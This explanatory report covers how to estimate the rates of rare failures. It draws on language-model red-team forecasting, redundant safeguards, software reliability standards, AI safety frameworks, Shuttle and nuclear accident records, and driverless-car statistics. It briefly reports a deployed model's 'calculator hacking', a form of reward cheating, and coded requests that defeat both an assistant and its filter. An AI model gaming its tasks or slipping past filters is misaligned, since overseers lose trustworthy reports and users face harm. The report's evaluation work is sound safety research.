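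Their method was generally more accurate than an older one when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. A regulator worried about catastrophes might therefore prefer the older method, but overestimating in these tests doesn't guarantee that it will give an upper bound elsewhere.

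### Forecasting from near misses

Importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures, which could be dangerous in itself if the failures are severe. Extrapolation avoids this by using near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the riskiest query that a model will meet in a large deployment from a much smaller test:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability. It can be informative even if no sampled answer was harmful, because testers can calculate the model's probability of writing a particular harmful sentence.
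2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and match each to the share of queries that score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score corresponds to about one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest to about one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
5. Extend the line to one query in n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

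The straight line comes from extreme value theory. It corresponds to a shape parameter ξ of zero, so the chance of exceeding a high score falls exponentially. In terms of probabilities, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a violation, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The factor is then 1.5, and the line gives these forecasts:

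| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces a violation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and fell to a factor of about 22 with 1,000 test queries. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten, had an average error of more than a factor of 200.

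About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% of all the forecasts were too low.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error was only about 1.5-fold. But the key information appeared often enough to measure its probability with a few hundred samples per query, so the test is weaker evidence about very rare failures.

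The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries. They also covered deployments only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. To forecast the first year of the assistant's use from 3,000 requests, the company would have to extrapolate by a factor of more than 100,000.

### How well the forecasts hold up

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the same method on 11 open-weight models, using real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. The score was based on a model's probability of beginning its answer with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts were too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the typical underestimate ranged from 5-fold to 246-fold. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

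A test of 44 prompts is smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used, but using more prompts did not remove the error. In a separate analysis of one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a similar score for deployments ten times as large as the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. With 5,000 test prompts, it was also too high for three of the four other scores they examined, such as the length of the answer. A company therefore cannot make the method safe by adding the same margin to every forecast.

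Schwarzer and Niekum identify several sources of error. The random choice of test prompts adds noise, which usually pushes the forecast up when testers fit the line to only ten scores. The true relationship may also curve away from the line in either direction. Finally, deployment may include a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test lacks. If a model's behaviour on common prompts does not help predict its behaviour on this kind, no forecast based on common prompts can account for the danger.

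They propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, then train the model so that the forecast from the test set matches the result on the deployment set. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it about threefold on the toxic prompts. But the training covered the same kinds of prompt that appeared in the final tests, so it can't be expected to make failures easier to forecast on kinds of prompt that were left out.

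Angell and colleagues also forecast risks using their estimates for whole answers instead of the probability of one sentence. From 30% of their reworded requests, they predicted the highest risks among the other 70% fairly accurately. This was an easier test than a real deployment because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

### Failures that the test never reaches

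The poison example shows how an estimate can be wrong without any warning. Suppose the assistant also gives dangerous instructions in response to one in 20,000 requests on other subjects, perhaps when users ask for certain kinds of fiction. The true violation rate is then about six in 100,000. The test includes 1,500 requests on other subjects, and there is a 93% chance that none of them produces a violation. In that case, the testers would see about 15 violations, all from requests about poisons, and estimate a rate of one in 100,000.

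The usual 95% margin of error, calculated from those 15 violations, would run from about 0.5 to 1.5 in 100,000. This range excludes the true rate because it reflects only random variation among the kinds of failure the test found. In the other 7% of tests, a violation on another subject would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to at least 68 in 100,000. The estimate is right on average across many tests, but in any single test it is far too low or far too high. If the testers had drawn only requests about poisons, even the average would be wrong.

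Simulations can miss failures because they leave out part of the real environment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. They did not oversample dangerous requests, so their estimates needed no reweighting that could introduce errors. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking", they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved.

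A provoked failure is conclusive evidence that the system can fail, and it may show developers what to repair. It does not show that the failure matters in practice. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in use, and can also miss more common ones by looking in the wrong place. Estimating a rate requires knowing how often the provoked situations occur and assuming that the test covers all the important kinds of failure. An upper bound must allow for failures that the test did not find. For the 3,000 requests in the example, the differences are large:

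| Claim | What the test supports |
|---|---|
| The assistant can give dangerous instructions | Certain, after 15 violations |
| Lower bound on the violation rate, with 95% confidence | About 1 in 160,000 |
| Estimated rate, if only requests about poisons cause violations | 1 in 100,000 |
| Upper bound, without that assumption, with 95% confidence | About 1 in 500 |
| True rate in the example | About 1 in 17,000 |

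The upper bound is so high because only 1,500 of the requests were about other subjects, which make up 99.9% of real use. It is twice the bound that 3,000 random requests without a violation would have given. Concentrating on dangerous requests improved the estimate of one kind of failure but left fewer trials for the others.

If an assistant has the same small chance of a violation on every request, a search that chooses its requests carefully is no more likely to find a violation than random testing, so the rule of three still applies. To claim a lower ceiling on the failure rate after a test finds no violations, the testers need some reason to believe that the chance of a violation varies between requests.

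## Arguments from design, redundancy and expert judgement

When engineers claim a failure rate too low for any test to show, they test the parts of the system and use its design to calculate how often the whole will fail. The calculation depends on how the parts fail together, and engineers usually know much less about that than about how often each part fails alone.

### Two safeguards and a shared cause

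A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. When any one of several failures would be enough, the analyst joins them with an OR gate and, if they are rare, adds their probabilities. When all of them must happen together, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose the company adds a filter that checks the assistant's answers before users see them. Weapon instructions now reach a user only if the assistant writes them and the filter misses them, so the fault tree has an AND gate. If each safeguard fails on one dangerous request in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. About 3,000 tests of each safeguard without a failure would support the one-in-1,000 figures, while testing the combination directly would take about three million.

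Now suppose that 1% of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, such as a request written in a code that neither the assistant nor the filter recognises. The shared cause defeats both safeguards on one request in 100,000. The remaining failures are independent and have a probability of 0.00099 for each safeguard, so the total is

0.00001 + 0.00099² ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 91,000. A shared cause behind only 1% of failures has made the combination fail 11 times as often. The table extends the calculation to other shares, and to a third safeguard that the same cause also defeats.

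| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

With a 1% share, the third safeguard barely helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. To measure that share, the company would have to test the filter on wrong answers the assistant itself produced. The 3,000 requests produced none, so the testers would probably write harmful answers themselves, and these would show little about which failures the two safeguards have in common.

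A fault tree also covers only the routes to an accident that the analyst thought of. If someone could steal a copy of the assistant and run it without the filter, that route belongs under an OR gate at the top of the tree. If the analyst leaves it out, the calculated risk will be too low, however accurate the other figures are.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers hoped to get independent safeguards by having several teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, all the versions run at once and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

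In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of the program's 241 outputs differed from that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

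Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. One program from the University of California failed on all 323 cases where one from the University of Virginia failed. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

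The published counts also show how much voting would have helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million. At least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 cases in a million, so a majority vote would have failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have failed about 640 times less often.

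Different programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 0 or 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

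The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not apply to other problems, and did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Daniels and Tudor report in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) that Les Hatton used the same data in 1997 to argue that three versions were still worth having where failures are expensive. Hatton estimated a five- to ninefold improvement, which is useful but far less than there would be if the versions failed independently.

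Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the approach again because language models make programs cheap to write. If one model writes all the versions, though, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did, because the model's training influences every version. Similarly, the company's filter may share the assistant's mistakes if it is a modified copy of the assistant.

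### Why experiments cannot establish independence

Finding no joint failures in a test would not show that programs fail independently at the rates that matter. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three versions of a program that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, a majority vote among them fails about once in 93 million hours. Without that assumption, the chance that the vote fails could be anything from zero to about 1% per hour.

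To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to show that each pair of versions fails together less often than that. This would take as much testing as a single program with the same target, and Butler and Finelli calculated that this is far more than anyone can do.

They also show how a long test could mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. If the testers then assumed independence, they would calculate a system failure rate of three in ten billion hours, which is about 300 times too low. An experiment can therefore refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot confirm it for ultra-reliable systems.

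Replacing the independence assumption with a more realistic model of joint failures does not help. Researchers could fit such a model only to programs that fail often enough to observe, and would then have to assume that it also holds for programs that almost never fail. Butler and Finelli accept that physical parts with separate power supplies and shielding may fail nearly independently, because engineers understand how they wear out and break. No comparable laws describe design mistakes, which come from human reasoning.

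### How much doubt an argument can bear

Tests cannot settle the question, so someone has to judge whether the argument for a low failure rate is right. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), work out how much an expert's doubt limits the conclusion. Suppose an expert believes that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most y, but gives a probability x that this is wrong, and says nothing more about how likely each failure rate is.

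The most pessimistic reading is that the system fails with probability y if the claim is right and on every demand if it is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand can never be lower than the expert's doubt about the claim. If an expert is 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a billion demands, that chance could still be just over 1%. Strengthening the claim to one in a trillion, with the same confidence, would change almost nothing.

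This result bears on the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The safety plan originally required the software that shuts down the reactor to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler backup without software. According to Bishop and colleagues, some of the reasoning seemed to be that people were fairly confident of one in 10,000, so they could treat one in 1,000 as certain. By the formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the one-in-10,000 figure. Nobody had stated how confident the assessors were. Later tests supported the one-in-1,000 figure.

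A few failure-free tests greatly lower the bound, because they rule out a system that fails every time. In one example, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 in 2,000 demands. Before testing, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, it is about 1 in 1,750. More failure-free demands bring it closer to 1 in 2,000 but never below, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults or a lower failure rate.

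The improvement is smaller over a long period of use. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident, from the design alone, that the assistant fails on no more than one request in a trillion. After 3,000 clean requests, the worst-case chance that the next request fails is about 1.2 in a million. But the worst-case chance of at least one failure during the first year, with its 365 million requests, is still about 1%. If the design argument is wrong, the assistant might fail once in ten million requests. Failures that rare would almost certainly not appear in 3,000 tests but would appear within the year.

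### When the argument is less reliable than its conclusion

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a similar point about scientific calculations of catastrophic risk. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

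Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total chance of catastrophe is then about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure. If catastrophe were certain whenever the argument failed, the formula would become x + y − xy. Bishop and colleagues therefore give the worst case, while Ord and colleagues allow that a flawed argument may still have a true conclusion.

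A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They divide possible errors into errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units. The 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's theory of the Earth's age gave 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

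Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from RHIC, an American collider, at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety when people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after RHIC had been running for five years.

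Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original. This is a reason not to treat the chance of a flaw as the chance of a catastrophe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) comes close to doing so. It takes a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine, is wrong, and says this chance mostly determines the upper bound on the risk. That is correct for an upper bound, but the best estimate could be far lower.

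Most of the disagreement is therefore about P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, for which there is rarely any data. Ord and colleagues use the LHC as an example. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that the LHC would destroy the Earth if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without further argument. A critic could reply that a collider is unlikely to destroy the planet to begin with, and that a flaw in one proof of safety does little to change that. This reply is weaker for a system such as the company's assistant, because some users will try to make it fail.

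Ord and colleagues answer several other objections. One is that uncertainty could lower the true risk as easily as raise it. They reply that when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any error means the true risk is higher. Another is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that not dropping it seems equally likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate would still be about one in ten million.

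### Ways to reduce the doubt

One remedy is to add a second argument that does not rely on the first. If an assessor gives each argument a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. A safety study of black holes at the LHC used this approach. It first argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that argument also failed, any black hole dangerous to the Earth would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

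Arguments, like programs, can fail from a shared cause. If a tenth of the doubt about each of two arguments comes from something they share, such as a team or a physical theory, the chance that both are wrong rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 930.

Another remedy is to try to prove that a small part of the system is correct. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter, describes a system with two channels. Channel A does the normal work and is too complicated to be perfect. Channel B's only job is to bring the system to a safe state if A fails, and it is simple enough that engineers might prove it correct. Let p be the chance that A fails on a random demand and r the chance that B contains any fault. The chance that both fail on a random demand is at most p × r, even if a faulty B always fails when A does.

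This avoids the problem that Knight and Leveson found. Two programs may both struggle with the same demands, but a program with no faults does not struggle with any. An assessor's doubts about the two channels can still have a common source, such as a misunderstanding of what the system should do. The chapter adds a probability C for this, which gives a total of

C + (1 − C) × p × r.

If p and r are both 1 in 1,000 and C is 1 in 100,000, the lowest value engineers may claim under British nuclear practice, the result is about 1.1 in 100,000. This matches the result for the two safeguards with a 1% shared cause, and again nearly all of it comes from the shared part.

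The company could use this method for refunds, because a few lines of code that block any payment above $500 are simple enough to check completely. It could not do the same for weapon instructions, because nobody can write an exact definition of a harmful answer for a proof to use. A proof also cannot show that the definition is the right one. Daniels and Tudor point out that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified. The requirements were unsafe, because they let the software push the nose fully down after a single sensor failed.

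Engineers can also limit the harm a failure can do. If a robot's motor is too weak to injure anyone, a mistake in the argument about its software matters much less. In Ord and colleagues' formula, such a limit lowers P(X | not A) without requiring more confidence in A. But this helps only if the limit is real. The designers of Castle Bravo were wrong about how tightly physics limited the size of the explosion.

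### Aviation software

Aviation's limit of one in a billion flight hours applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the software by itself. In the fault tree for such a condition, engineers assign failure rates to physical parts. For software, they follow the DO-178C standard, which sets a level of rigour according to how much harm a fault could do. Higher levels require more reviews, tests and independent checks.

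Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that meeting one of these levels does not establish a program's failure rate. The standard also says that the available methods for predicting software reliability did not give results people could trust. The billion-hour figure for the whole condition therefore rests partly on a judgement that careful development is good enough. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that this fell far short of the assurance needed.

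Daniels and Tudor reply that the approach has worked. They say that in nearly 30 years, no passenger jet was lost because software developed to this standard or its predecessor failed to meet its requirements. That record is reassuring about the development process, but it does not establish a failure rate for a new program.

Regulators also disagree about redundancy. Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022 that the European regulator, EASA, would not rely on careful development alone to prevent a total loss of flight controls, and was promoting different software in separate channels. The FAA took a different view. Daniels and Tudor thought the research behind EASA's position did not support it, and called for more experiments like Knight and Leveson's.

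### Integrity levels and "proven in use"

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, attaches numbers to its four safety integrity levels. An annex lists how much failure-free operation would support each level.

| Level | Failures per demand, for systems that act on demand | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous systems | Clean hours, 95% confidence |
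|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

These amounts follow from the rule of three, applied to the stricter end of each range. But the standard does not require anyone to show that software reaches the rate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain that it recommends development methods for each level instead, and they know of very few cases in which engineers have also demonstrated the rate. Bishop and colleagues add that the standard does not say how confident an assessor should be that a system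 belongs to its level. A British advisory group discussed a principle that confidence should be as high as reasonably practicable, to complement the existing principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, but the idea was not yet widely accepted when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

The annex has encouraged companies to argue that existing software is "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case, in which a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants an assessor to approve it for level 3. They argue that this evidence is usually not enough, because future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones and the logs must have recorded every failure.

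Small differences between software's old use and its new one can matter. Some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old use but sometimes occurs in the new one, the clean record does not predict how reliable the software will be in the new use. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

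Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical claims about software. They describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also object that running a million copies for an hour each gives little evidence about whether one copy can run for two hours, since a program may accumulate information that eventually makes it fail.

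In a published reply, Littlewood and Strigini agree that the leap-year test would be worthless, but call it a textbook mistake. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, testers need to sample the dates on which people will use it. They see such misuse as a reason to do the statistics properly rather than abandon them. Both sides reject simply adding up hours. Littlewood and Strigini's argument is stronger for a system such as a reactor's shutdown software, which responds to separate demands that testers can simulate. Daniels and Tudor's doubts are hard to answer for an operating system with years of stored data and constantly changing inputs.

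### Numbers in AI safety frameworks

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. No developer stated the risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity.

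Several frameworks did include numbers, but they mostly described how bad an outcome would have to be or how capable a model was:

| Developer | What it put a number on | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | How likely such harm may be |
| OpenAI | A threshold for AI self-improvement: a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | How this relates to the chance of harm |
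| xAI | Misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage | How likely it may be, and any limit for loss of control |

Google DeepMind's framework referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. The company declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, because it considered its thresholds exploratory. No developer scored more than 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to consider other companies' practices. Anthropic, for example, said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them.

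These scores measure the companies' written commitments, not what they do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Aviation regulators state how often a catastrophic failure may happen, even though aviation refuses to give software a failure rate. A developer could argue that it has the same reason to refuse, because a made-up probability would be worse than none. But without a stated limit on catastrophic failures, Stelling and colleagues point out, a developer decides how much risk is acceptable through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders cannot easily see when it has lowered its standards.

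Some frameworks call for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the vast majority of published work on safety cases for advanced AI is qualitative. The typical argument is that a finished model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards would contain it. They object that engineers in other industries build a safety case throughout a system's development, rather than relying on a failure to find problems at the end. An aircraft engine is safe because of many earlier design decisions, which the final tests help to confirm.

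Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for AI systems, whose behaviour is uncertain and partly random. But they suggest that developers' existing capability thresholds could develop into something like integrity levels, with an industry standard for each hazard. As IEC 61508 shows, an assessor could not determine how likely a catastrophe is from such levels alone.

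If the company did set a limit, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe in the first year, it could work out what its safety case had to achieve. Suppose assessors thought the main argument had a 1% chance of being wrong. Even if the argument implied no risk when sound, the company would need separate evidence that the chance of catastrophe would be at most 1% if the argument failed. That evidence might come from a limit on what the assistant can do, or from a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses.

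## Operating records of deployed systems

Once a system is in service, every use is also a trial under real conditions. If the company's assistant handled all 365 million requests in its first year without a violation, the 95% ceiling would be about one violation in 122 million requests, compared with one in 1,000 from the 3,000 test requests. But the company must take the risk before it gets this evidence, and the evidence is valid only if someone would notice a violation. Spacecraft, nuclear reactors and driverless cars now have records long enough to compare with earlier predictions.

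### The Space Shuttle

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At a rate of one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

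A safety officer had studied the record of earlier rockets, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 flights failed. That is a failure rate of about 4.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 5%. Feynman thought one in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate just below one in 100. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

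Accounts of NASA's official risk estimate differ. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA director said in the 1990s that the agency's estimate before Challenger was one in 10,000. A study done for NASA just after the accident put the risk at one in 78.

The Shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last flight, and 135 times in all. The second loss was Columbia, in 2003. If each flight is an independent trial with the same risk, the record gives these limits:

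| Record | Losses | Flights | Observed rate | 95% limits on the chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Challenger accident | 0 | 24 | 0 | At most 11.7% |
| Including Challenger | 1 | 25 | 4% | 0.1% to 20% |
| Whole programme | 2 | 135 | 1.5% | 0.2% to 5.3% |

The 24 successful flights could not settle the argument between engineers and managers, because a run that long had a 79% chance of occurring at the engineers' rate of one in 100 and was almost certain at the managers' rate. One loss was much more informative, because the managers' rate gave only a one-in-4,000 chance of any loss in 25 flights. Over the whole programme, the chance of two or more losses was about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers' rate.

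*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of the early flights. According to a newspaper report quoted in Westgard's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (2011), the chance of a catastrophe was one in nine on each of the first nine flights and one in ten on each of the next 16, which included Challenger's last. If those figures are right, NASA had a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. The 11.7% ceiling from those 24 flights was barely above the risk that NASA later calculated, though it may have looked absurdly pessimistic in 1985.

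The revised figures are model estimates, not measurements. They imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights and a 25% chance of one or none, which is compatible with the single loss that occurred. They also suggest that risk fell greatly over time, which the average of one loss in 68 flights does not show. Two losses are too few to measure such a fall directly.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen, used fault trees and similar diagrams of two American plants to estimate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1979, part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for fewer than 500 reactor-years in total, so at the study's rate the chance of a melt by that time was at most about 2.5%.

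A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in 1986, and three cores melted at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, over which the study's rate predicts one melt. Whether the record contradicts that rate depends on how one counts the Fukushima melts.

| What counts as one event | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year | 95% interval | Chance of at least this many at the study's rate |
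|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each damaged core | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 | 0.4% |
| Each accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 | 8% |

The intervals assume independent events, but one tsunami cut the power to all three Fukushima reactors. It is therefore fairer to count accidents than cores in this calculation, and the interval for accidents barely includes one in 20,000. Counting cores is still the right way to estimate how many reactors will be destroyed.

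The result also depends on how much fuel has to melt for an accident to count. Some fuel melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding these three accidents brings the total to six, and the chance of at least six at the study's rate is about 0.06%.

Defenders of nuclear power object to pooling all these reactors. Chernobyl's design could become more reactive as its cooling water boiled, and it lacked the kind of containment building that surrounded most Western reactors. Fukushima's emergency power supply was badly exposed to flooding. Operators have since modified older plants, and engineers have designed new ones partly to avoid these faults. The average accident rate for all reactors since the 1950s may therefore be a poor estimate of the risk at a plant that opens this year.

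Critics reply that every disaster looks exceptional once its cause is known. If analysts exclude each accident because operators have fixed its cause, the count will always be zero, even though the next accident may have a cause that nobody has fixed. A fair exclusion needs a rule that would have applied before the accident, and it must also remove the safe years of similar reactors.

The American record alone is consistent with both the study's rate and one 20 times higher. American reactors have had one core melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years, which gives a 95% interval from about one melt per 200,000 reactor-years to one per 900.

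Dividing the record by date has a similar problem. Roughly 4,000 of the 20,000 reactor-years and two of the three large accidents came before the end of 1986. The rate seems to have fallen eightfold, from one accident per 2,000 reactor-years to one per 16,000, but even if the risk had never changed, there would be about a 10% chance of at least two of the three accidents falling in the first fifth of the record.

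Designers of some new reactors calculate core-damage rates below one in a million reactor-years. Confirming such a rate from operating records would take three million reactor-years without core damage, or about 7,000 years for a fleet the size of today's. The operating record of a new design can therefore only test whether the calculated rate is wrong by a factor of thousands.

### Crashes of driverless cars

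In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data on nearly 100 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles to collect if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers.

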